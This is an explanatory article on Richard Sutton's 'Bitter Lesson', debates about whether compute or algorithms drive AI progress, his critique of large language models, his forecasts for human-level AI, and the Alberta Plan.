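# Richard Sutton on the Bitter Lesson, human-level AI and the alarm about AI risk

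## Who is Richard Sutton, and has "The Bitter Lesson" held up?

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the 1980s he developed temporal-difference learning, which lets a machine learn from changes in its own predictions instead of waiting for a final result. With Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, he wrote the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. It had more than 75,000 citations by 2025, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. He also led the Edmonton laboratory of DeepMind, Google's AI company, until Google's parent company closed the laboratory in 2023. He and Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing.

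Many people who haven't read the textbook know Sutton for "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 blog post about which kinds of AI methods work best in the long run. Many of his later claims about language models and how to reach human-level AI build on that post.

In supervised learning, a program sees examples together with the right answers, such as photographs with labels, and learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions without being told which are right. It observes what happens, receives a number that measures how well things are going, and changes its behavior to increase that number. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of human text, then usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. Compute is the amount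 of calculation available to train or run such a system.

Temporal-difference learning deals with rewards that come late. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends, so the program keeps a value function V, its running prediction of the outcome from each position. After moving from position s to position s′ it makes a correction:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

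Here r is any immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and α sets the size of the correction. In plainer terms, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that capturing a piece raises the prediction of winning, and that this rise immediately reinforces the capture.

### The essay of 13 March 2019

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective, "by a large margin". He meant methods that keep improving as compute grows and do not rely on built-in human knowledge. He named two, learning and search. Search means trying out many possible continuations and comparing them.

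The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. But a research project lasts only a few years, and most researchers work as if their compute were fixed. The natural way to improve a system on a fixed budget is to build in what people already know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but later the gains level off, and the hand-built parts make the system harder to scale up. By then compute is far cheaper, and someone with a simpler method and a much larger computer gets better results. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the losing approach is the one researchers preferred.

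Sutton gave four examples. In chess, a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a US government competition in the 1970s built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer the likeliest sequence of sounds or words behind a recording. Deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to program in edges, cylinders and other hand-designed features. Deep networks replaced these and kept only convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in the image) and a few invariances.

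Sutton's essay makes a historical claim, gives advice and implies a forecast. The four historical cases are hard to dispute, although he picked them himself and did not count cases that went the other way. He advises researchers to stop building in human ideas about space, objects or other agents, and to build only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things. The history does not justify that advice for everyone. A team with a two-year deadline and a fixed budget may do best with domain knowledge, which Sutton grants always helps in the short term. The implied forecast is that the next winner will again be whatever makes best use of more compute. In the 2019 essay, Sutton supports this only with the past pattern and the expectation that compute will keep getting cheaper.

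### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The clearest test comes from DeepMind, which built its Go program first with human knowledge and then without it. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had first learned to predict strong human players' moves, through supervised learning on some 30 million positions from their games, and had then improved by playing itself. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started from random play, given only the rules, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then used nearly the same method for AlphaZero, which beat the leading programs in chess and the Japanese game shogi.

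In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast of 2026, Sutton said the result made him feel vindicated, but also that it "could have gone either way", since prior knowledge can help. He told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaling up of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, with an added innovation in how it searched. (He also said that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning where AlphaGo had waited for final outcomes. DeepMind's published account has AlphaZero learning from final outcomes too.)

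AlphaZero did keep one very useful piece of prior knowledge, the rules, which gave it a perfect simulator and an unambiguous score. Sutton makes much the same point: in games and formal mathematics the program is given the effects of each move, and elsewhere it has to learn them. So the experiment shows that human *examples* became unnecessary in a domain where practice was unlimited and nearly free. It is weaker evidence about, say, running a company. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) raises this problem for people building AI agents for business, who often cannot define a good output precisely enough for a machine to optimize it.

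The same article points out that chess has since become an awkward case for the Bitter Lesson. The top program, Stockfish, combines search rules that volunteers have tuned over many years with a small neural network that they added in 2020 and that runs on an ordinary processor. This partly supports Sutton, since search is one of his two general methods and a learned evaluation replaced the hand-written one. But Stockfish's strength also depends a good deal on people who know a lot about making chess programs efficient.

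### Tests beyond the chosen cases

Two studies from 2024 looked for evidence of the lesson elsewhere. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins had language models score 20 years of titles and abstracts from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, on how closely the work followed Sutton's principles. They found a clear move toward general-purpose learning and heavier use of compute. This shows what researchers chose to do, but it is weak evidence that they chose well, since a whole field can follow a fashion.

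In a paper subtitled "the Bitter Lesson of Reinforcement Learning", Nauman and colleagues tested more than 60 actor-critic agents, in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good those actions are, on 14 simulated control tasks from two benchmarks. Some agents used fixes invented for known problems in reinforcement learning. Others used generic regularization, the standard techniques that keep any neural network from overfitting or becoming unstable. The generic techniques usually helped more, and a simple agent with the right ones could solve tasks that had mostly needed more elaborate designs. This supports the idea that general methods beat specialized ones, but the experiment did not test whether their advantage grows with compute, which is central to Sutton's claim.

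A better test of that part came from computer vision. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer, the network design behind LLMs, on images cut into small patches, which removed most of the structure that convolution builds in. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million. At large enough scale, vision systems no longer needed convolution, the one piece of human design that Sutton's essay had described them as still using.

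### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had used convolution as his opening example against Sutton. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), published six days after Sutton's essay, argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this from scratch would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training regime for each problem. They assemble and label the training sets too, which Brooks considered "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He described a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way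 of recovering an object's true color from the pixels.

Brooks also complained about the resources that large-scale computing needs. Large training runs were already too expensive for most universities, Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20 watts. He thought a better lesson was to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

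The image transformer is evidence against his point about convolution, but he looks right about money. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. Moore's law at the rate Sutton usually quotes, a doubling every 18 months, would supply two-thirds of one doubling a year. Most of the rest presumably came from developers buying more machines and running them longer. Cheaper computation, the essay's "ultimate reason" for the lesson, therefore explains perhaps a third of the growth.

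Sutton has not written a point-by-point answer, but his 2026 account of the lesson amounts to one. "You need fancy algorithms", he told Sequoia Capital, so long as they scale with computation. He objects to methods that scale with human input. On this reading, the work of most of Brooks's network designers fits the lesson, while labeling images by hand does not. The reading is sensible and the 2019 text allows it, but it makes the lesson easier to defend after the fact, because any clever idea that succeeds on a large computer can count as a confirmation. Testing the claim requires checking whether an algorithm's advantage grows as compute does.

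### Better algorithms or more compute?

A few years ago, the usual view was that most AI progress had come from more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found large gains from algorithms but concluded that scaling compute had "likely dominated". But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had generally overestimated the figure.

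That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as text training, according to backslashN (2026) in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter there observed that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic has the data to know, but *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), notes that the company has not published which algorithms mattered or how much each contributed.

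An outside estimate does show its working. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then fitted

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the algorithms. To find k they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training recipe. They got about 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), roughly six, every year.

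The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Algorithms would then account for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest. This split is very uncertain. All the estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, and depending on the generation, the yearly gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at the error of 13 OpenAI models in predicting text from OpenAI's own codebase. Since about February 2026, that error has been falling roughly seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. A plot of error against date doesn't show how much of the speedup came from larger training runs and how much from cleverer ones, so it does not settle the argument either way.

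The study by Gundlach and colleagues bears most directly on Sutton's claim because they asked whether the value of an algorithm depends on scale. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tried, such as better activation functions and normalization, gave about the same modest benefit at every size, and their combined benefit was less than tenfold.

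They then extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more data. Both changes help more when a developer has more compute. This is close to what Sutton means by fancy algorithms that scale, and it makes the question "algorithms or compute?" much less meaningful. The extrapolation is long, however, because their largest network had only 29 million weights. They also studied only the initial text training, so their results don't cover the reinforcement learning behind many of the gains since 2023.

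Finding new algorithms takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who cannot run experiments cannot tell which of their ideas work. In his simple model, progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute for the same researchers speeds progress by about 37%. The exponents are a modeling choice, so this estimate should be treated with caution. But Kaplan, who emphasizes algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

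### Are language models a case of the lesson?

Many people in the industry have read "The Bitter Lesson" as a justification for building ever larger language models. Sutton's own view is mixed. He told Patel that LLMs are clearly a way of using massive computation, and that he was surprised at how well neural networks handled language. But he said LLMs are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs the next approach built on human knowledge to lose out as the essay describes. A year later he told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they gained hugely by absorbing the internet but are then held back by the finite supply of human text.

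Sutton's argument against LLMs is in some tension with his 2019 essay. The winning speech and vision systems learned from large collections of human speech and of images that people had labeled, and Sutton included "huge training sets" in the winning approach. He warned against human knowledge that researchers program in, but with LLMs he counts the training data as human knowledge too. AlphaZero gives him a reason to, since DeepMind mainly discarded a data set of human games between AlphaGo and its successors. But this extends the original lesson, and one can accept the essay without accepting the extension.

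As a prediction, "The Bitter Lesson" remains open. Sutton himself said "we just have to see" in his MIT lecture of May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). So far, no system trained purely on its own experience has overtaken LLMs as a general-purpose AI. LLM developers have meanwhile added a great deal of reinforcement learning after the training on human text, which is roughly the order in which AlphaGo learned. Sutton objects to starting from human knowledge partly because he thinks people get psychologically locked into it. His fuller argument that LLMs are a dead end is that they lack goals and don't learn during use.

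Sutton does not treat the lesson as a law. In 2025 Patel asked him whether painstaking hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again once there were millions of AIs doing research, whose numbers could grow as fast as compute. "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" Sutton replied. He said it was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. 自由時報 reports that Claude already writes code and runs experiments for the engineers who build its successors, so Patel's scenario has begun in a small way. Sutton's original contrast between expert ingenuity and compute depended on ingenuity being scarce while compute kept getting cheaper. It weakens to the extent that developers can use compute to produce that ingenuity.

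## Why does Sutton call large language models a dead end, and is he right?

The phrase "dead end" comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who used it in the title of his September 2025 interview with Sutton. Sutton never says it in their long exchange about LLMs. He told Patel that trying to get by without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". The difference matters because a poor starting place may only delay progress. Sutton also made several claims that don't depend on one another. At the end of 2026, his claim that LLMs stop learning once people start using them still looks strong, but his claim that they are a bad foundation looks weak.

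### Predicting people and predicting the world

LLMs start out by predicting human text, so Sutton concludes that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A model of the world has to predict what will happen, and in his view LLMs only mimic people who have such a model.

Patel objected that an LLM can predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton agreed that it would give an answer but denied that this was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because an unexpected reply from the user would not change the network. Patel then pointed out that during training the network guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts when it guesses wrong. Sutton replied that the token is the system's own action, the thing it ought to say, and not the world's response to that action.

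This understates what the text contains. Laboratory reports describe a procedure and then give the result, so a network that learns to predict the next line also has to predict outcomes, at least as people have recorded them. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, objected that denying LLMs a world model defines the term by how such a model should be built rather than by what the system can do. He granted that nobody trains LLMs specifically to model how their own actions will affect the world. Much of this dispute is about words, but Sutton's remark about surprise raises a substantive question, which is whether a system learns anything from being wrong.

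### Goals and right answers

Sutton likes a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. Without a goal, he argued, no reply is right or wrong, and no feedback can show which reply was better.

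Sutton used this to reject a compromise that Patel kept offering. Patel argued that training on human text gives an LLM a prior, a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem. The model would then get some answers right, and reinforcement learning could build on them. Sutton answered that a prior is a first guess at some truth, and that the LLM framework has no truth to guess at.

That is a fair description of a network that has only learned to predict text, but not of one that developers go on to reward for correct answers. Patel brought up the models that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton replied that mathematics was different, because there "they can have a goal to find the proof". This concession largely supports Patel's argument. If finding a proof is a goal, then what a network has learned from human mathematics is a prior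 for pursuing that goal, and experiments can show whether it helps.

The evidence so far favors Patel. He noted afterward that nobody knows how to get a model to solve Olympiad problems or write whole applications by reinforcement learning from scratch. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, had tried something similar. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, about his work on OpenAI's Universe project, where an agent had to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that begins by pressing keys at random rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs, and Karpathy finds them far more competent. His experience shows that human data makes the first successes frequent enough to learn from, though one early failure doesn't prove that learning from scratch is hopeless.

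### Squirrels and zebras

Sutton points to animals as evidence that minds can do without such data. Nobody gives a squirrel examples of correct muscle movements, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us nearly all the way to human intelligence. He makes the same argument even about school. A child may hear that the capital of France is Paris, he told Sequoia Capital in 2026, but still has to work out alone which muscles to move to say it. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error.

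In *Animals vs Ghosts*, his written reply to the interview, Karpathy (2025) agreed that animals don't do supervised learning but objected that they don't start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which leaves no time for trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet, so he calls this first stage of training, known as pretraining, "our crappy evolution".

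Patel later pointed out a weakness in that analogy. Three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning more than it provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, and that the knowledge is probably holding the networks back because they rely on it too much. This is close to Sutton's own worry, although Karpathy considers pretraining necessary.

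### A world too big to learn in advance

In continual learning, a system keeps changing its network's weights while people use it. Sutton finds the term silly because he thinks all learning is continual. LLM developers train a network, freeze its weights and release it. After that, a conversation can change the text the network works from, but not the weights.

Sutton thinks this can never be enough because of the big world hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can hold the right response to everything, so it must rely on severe approximations. These should fit the part of the world the agent ends up in, which nobody can arrange beforehand. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what their particular clients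 want, and knowing what the average client wants is a poor substitute.

For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data, training material that developers generate with programs, "just a big mistake". Any such program describes a tiny world. His interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed to self-driving car companies that train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulator's errors, so their labor limited how far the method could go. He does not object to simulation itself, but wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

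Sutton turned these ideas into a forecast with David Silver, his former student, who had led the work on AlphaGo. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), their paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" described a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Sutton told Patel that experience is a stream of sensation, action and reward that runs for the agent's whole life. In his view, knowledge consists of statements about that stream, such as what will follow a given action, so the agent can test what it knows against what happens next. But one of the paper's own examples of learning from experience, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with human data. It learned from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs before generating about a hundred million of its own.

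The usual reply to the big world argument is that LLMs already adapt within their context, the text of the current conversation or task. Patel sees a resemblance to human continual learning in this, and Karpathy adds that agents can write notes to files and reread them later. Patel also calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token of context, some 35 million times as much. So context is a rich kind of memory, but its length is limited, and what an LLM works out there is lost unless it is saved as text. Notes can record facts and instructions quite well, but they are much worse at conveying a skill or the kind of new concept that networks form by changing their weights.

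Patel also concedes that an LLM rewarded only for the final outcome learns roughly one bit from each attempt, even when the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals pick up far more because they learn from everything they observe along the way. The obvious fix is to train the model on everything it observes too, but Patel's researcher friends tell him the simplest version doesn't work very well.

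### Generalization and getting locked in

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Sutton told Patel that it "will not make you generalize well". He argued that it finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favors the one that also works on new problems. When networks do generalize, he credits the researchers who tinkered with them until they did.

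Patel thought LLMs had plainly improved at generalizing, since they had gone from solving simple sums to solving any Olympiad-type problem. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had already seen in training, and that if only one solution gets all the problems right, finding it isn't generalization. The first answer was a reasonable worry about exam questions, but it hardly applies to the open problems that AI solved in 2026, because nobody had a solution to put in the training data. The second would disqualify most success in mathematics, which makes his claim very hard to test.

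Sutton claims, generalizing from history, that people who start from human knowledge end up stuck with it. Patel answered with a counterexample from the same history. AlphaGo started from human knowledge and still became superhuman, before AlphaZero did. Javed, Sutton's closest collaborator, offers a commercial version of the claim. He says a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and companies with a product to sell can't accept that. Yet he also told Sequoia Capital, "We can do as much pre-training as we want", provided the model goes on learning afterward. He thinks developers would have to train a new model with different algorithms to achieve this, rather than adding it to an existing one. Javed therefore seems to object much more to models that stop learning after training than to the use of human data.

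### Can a mimic discover anything?

In June 2026 Sutton made a narrower argument in a recorded speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes generative AI exactly. In his view, its output can be good when it follows the training data and novel when it follows the random choices built into the system, but never both at once.

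Discovery, in his account, requires trying many things (variation), seeing which work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention). Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. Generative AI has the variation, but supervised learning leaves it no way to evaluate what it produces as it runs, so good new ideas appear and are lost. A person can do the evaluating, for instance by picking the best of twenty generated pictures, but a fully autonomous system needs an explicit goal that is available to the system itself.

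Sutton exempted many systems from this criticism, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, the racing program GT Sophy, AlphaFold (which predicts protein shapes), AlphaProof, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He also granted that developers have "augmented" some language models into something more than generative AI. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* takes this to cover models extended with search, verifiers, tools or reinforcement learning. On that reading, his criticism applies to hardly any leading model of 2026.

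The claim that output is either random or based on data overlooks output that is both. An LLM chooses at random among continuations that its training has made plausible, so the result can differ from every training example and still be right. Sutton says later in the speech that variation is always "partly informed and partly blind". Exempting AlphaFold is also awkward, because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Many of its predictions for other proteins were still both new and accurate.

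His point about evaluation is much better, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. The chance of at least one correct proof in 3,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

When a model produces a handful of good proofs among thousands of bad ones, it needs a reliable checker to turn them into discoveries. The model's initial success rate matters just as much, because if it succeeds only once in a trillion attempts, even a perfect checker will almost never have a proof to accept. Training on human mathematics is a way to raise that rate enough for the checker to be useful.

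### The mathematics of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a good test because a solution is new by definition and is either right or wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of such problems within a few months. On November 20, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

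Anthropic followed on December 2 with a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude research model found an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof from scratch and passing it through three separate proof checkers.

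Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a detailed account of how it trained the models responsible, but their disclosures suggest that these were general-purpose LLMs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results came from an early version of Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also advertises for spreadsheets and slides. Karpathy noted that by 2025 leading labs had made reinforcement learning after pretraining standard practice.

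So these results don't refute the June speech. The models had almost certainly learned from rewards as well as examples, they had an explicit goal, and people or proof checkers checked their output. Sutton can say that the reinforcement learning and the checking made the discoveries possible. A cleaner test would be to give the same problems to the same networks before any reinforcement learning.

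The results count against the view that LLMs are the wrong place to start. These systems began with human text and went on to prove things no human had managed to prove. They don't seem to have relied on enormous blind search. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, although that may leave out failed attempts at other problems. The model wrote its arguments in formal, checkable form only after finding them, which suggests it was already judging its own steps fairly well without a proof checker.

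Sutton had given one answer a year before the breakthroughs, so he didn't invent it to explain them away. In 2025 he told Patel that mathematics, where the rules are given, is "more like standard planning", whereas "The empirical world has to be learned." The distinction is correct, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a model can learn how an unfamiliar factory behaves. But it narrows his thesis considerably, because he counts planning as an essential part of intelligence, and LLMs turn out to be an excellent basis for at least one demanding form of it. In 2026 he said that no system learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, but only in the small worlds of board games and Atari.

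### Frozen weights

Sutton's best remaining argument is that the models' "weights never change", as he told Sequoia Capital. This is still broadly true of popular assistants in 2026. They can save notes about a user, but the developer makes lasting changes to the network only by training a new version. Javed named two exceptions, both from the coding company Cursor: its Tab autocomplete model and, he thinks, its Composer model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes a single update for everyone. A user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with all the others.

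Updating on one person's data is much harder because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what the network has already learned. Large batches from many users avoid the problem, but most uses don't supply them. Javed compares LLMs with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first these people can't walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet, replacing the way they had walked all their lives. No widely used LLM can relearn like that while in use.

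Patel argued with Sutton for most of an hour but ended up agreeing with him about the long run. Patel expects LLMs to reach human-level AI first, but thinks the systems they then build will "almost certainly" follow Sutton's vision. In 2026 Sutton estimated that language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He didn't say how to measure this, and he was talking about fluent use of language, so it's unclear whether the figure includes what reinforcement learning has added to these models. In the same answer he called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and complained only that people treat them as all of AI.

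## When does Sutton expect human-level AI, and how does he plan to build it?

Sutton has long estimated when people might build human-level AI, usually giving a one-in-four chance by 2030 and even odds by 2040. He has a written twelve-step plan for getting there and, since July 2026, a company as well. He says the second step is still unfinished.

### The same numbers for eleven years

Sutton's figures go back at least to 3 January 2015, when he spoke at the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). In his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves" by 2030, a 50% chance that they would by 2040, and a 10% chance that they never would. That leaves 40% for after 2040. The only reason he listed for it never happening was that humanity might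 destroy itself first.

A year later, in the abstract for UBC Computer Science's *The Future of AI* (2016), he wrote that superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well arrive "within our lifetimes". DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning*, an undated second-hand summary of a podcast, repeats the 2015 percentages but applies them to understanding the fundamentals of intelligence. In March 2025 BetaKit reported a one in four chance by 2030 and a 50/50 chance by 2040, once for "human-like intelligence" and once for "something resembling AGI". That June he told an audience in Singapore that super-intelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

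Reports from Shanghai, where Sutton spoke on 19 July 2026, give slightly different forecasts. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports him saying that AGI might need another 5, 10 or even 20 years. An interview in the business outlet Yicai, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), gives a median of 2040 that could prove 10 years early or 20 years late. The interview presents this as the industry's estimate, but it may well be Sutton's own, since he has used the same median since 2015.

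A second Yicai article, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026), is the only one to quote Sutton as giving a 10% chance, not 25%, of a deep understanding of intelligence by 2030. It has his usual 50% by 2040. He introduced this as his standard forecast, which suggests that the 10% is a slip or a translation error. It could also be a real revision, since 2030 was by then less than four years away.

Sutton's estimates barely changed while LLMs went from nothing to proving theorems. But a forecast that stays the same as its deadline approaches implies a higher chance per year. A 25% chance spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2015 to 2030 comes to about 2% a year. By early 2025 only five of those years were left, and at the old rate the chance of human-level AI in that time was about 9%. Repeating 25% then implies nearly 6% a year, three times the original rate. Even the 10% from Shanghai implies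 about 3% a year. Sutton may have become more optimistic about the near term, but it seems more likely that he was repeating a familiar figure without recalculating it.

LLMs have not shortened Sutton's forecast because he does not equate their progress with progress in the science of intelligence. In another Shanghai speech, which 新浪财经's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能（超冷静发言）* (2026) printed in Chinese, he denied that this science is advancing quickly, described recent AI as mostly large-scale pattern recognition, and said that people should not confuse intelligence with computation. He also told Yicai that the past eight years had somewhat disappointed him, because the industry turned to human data after AlphaZero had shown what a program could learn by itself.

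### What would count as success?

That reason works only if the forecast is about understanding intelligence. In his keynote, which Amii summarizes in *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), the goal was again to understand intelligence well enough to create greater beings, or to become them. A company could build "something resembling AGI", a machine that does everything people do, without anyone being able to explain how it works. Researchers could also work out the principles of intelligence but lack the hardware to use them.

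"Human-like intelligence" is harder to judge. The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 exceed nearly everyone at one of the most demanding things people do, and a generous judge might say they resemble AGI. But if human-like means learning a new job over several months, as a person does, a system with frozen weights doesn't qualify. BetaKit's two phrases are the outlet's paraphrases, so their exact wording is limited evidence of his views. The 2015 definition is the best one for scoring his forecast, because Sutton wrote it himself and it requires both the understanding and the machine.

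The forecast also has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that 2030 passes without success. The original 25% for the years up to 2030 is gone, and 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points belong to 2031–2040:

$$P(\text{by 2040} \mid \text{not by 2030}) = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If Sutton still offers even odds for 2040 at that point, he will have become more optimistic, even if he says he stands by his forecast. With the 10% figure from Shanghai, the answer would be 44%.

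Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Sutton's 25% for human-level AI by 2030 will score 0.0625 if it hasn't arrived by then and 0.5625 if it has. His 50% for 2040 will score 0.25 either way, so it can't count for or against him. A single event is also little evidence of whether someone's probabilities are good, because that depends on many forecasts. Events given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time.

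One of Sutton's 2015 projections has already proved too slow. His slides included a graph showing that the best Go programs had improved steadily since a new kind of search was introduced in the mid-2000s. If that trend continued, a computer would become world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol fourteen months after the talk, after DeepMind combined search with deep networks. Sutton's longer forecast also relies on a steady trend, the falling price of computation, and a new method could make it wrong in the same way.

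### The Alberta Plan

Sutton wrote "The Alberta Plan for AI Research" in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, two colleagues at the University of Alberta. It describes an agent with four parts, all of which keep learning for as long as the agent runs:

- Perception turns the stream of observations into a summary of the current situation, called the state.
- The policy picks an action that suits the state.
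- The value function predicts how much reward will follow.
- The transition model predicts what state an action will lead to, so that the agent can try out actions in its head before taking them.

Sutton describes the Alberta Plan as a retreat, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*. He wants to isolate each problem in the simplest setting where it still occurs, solve it there, and only then add complications.

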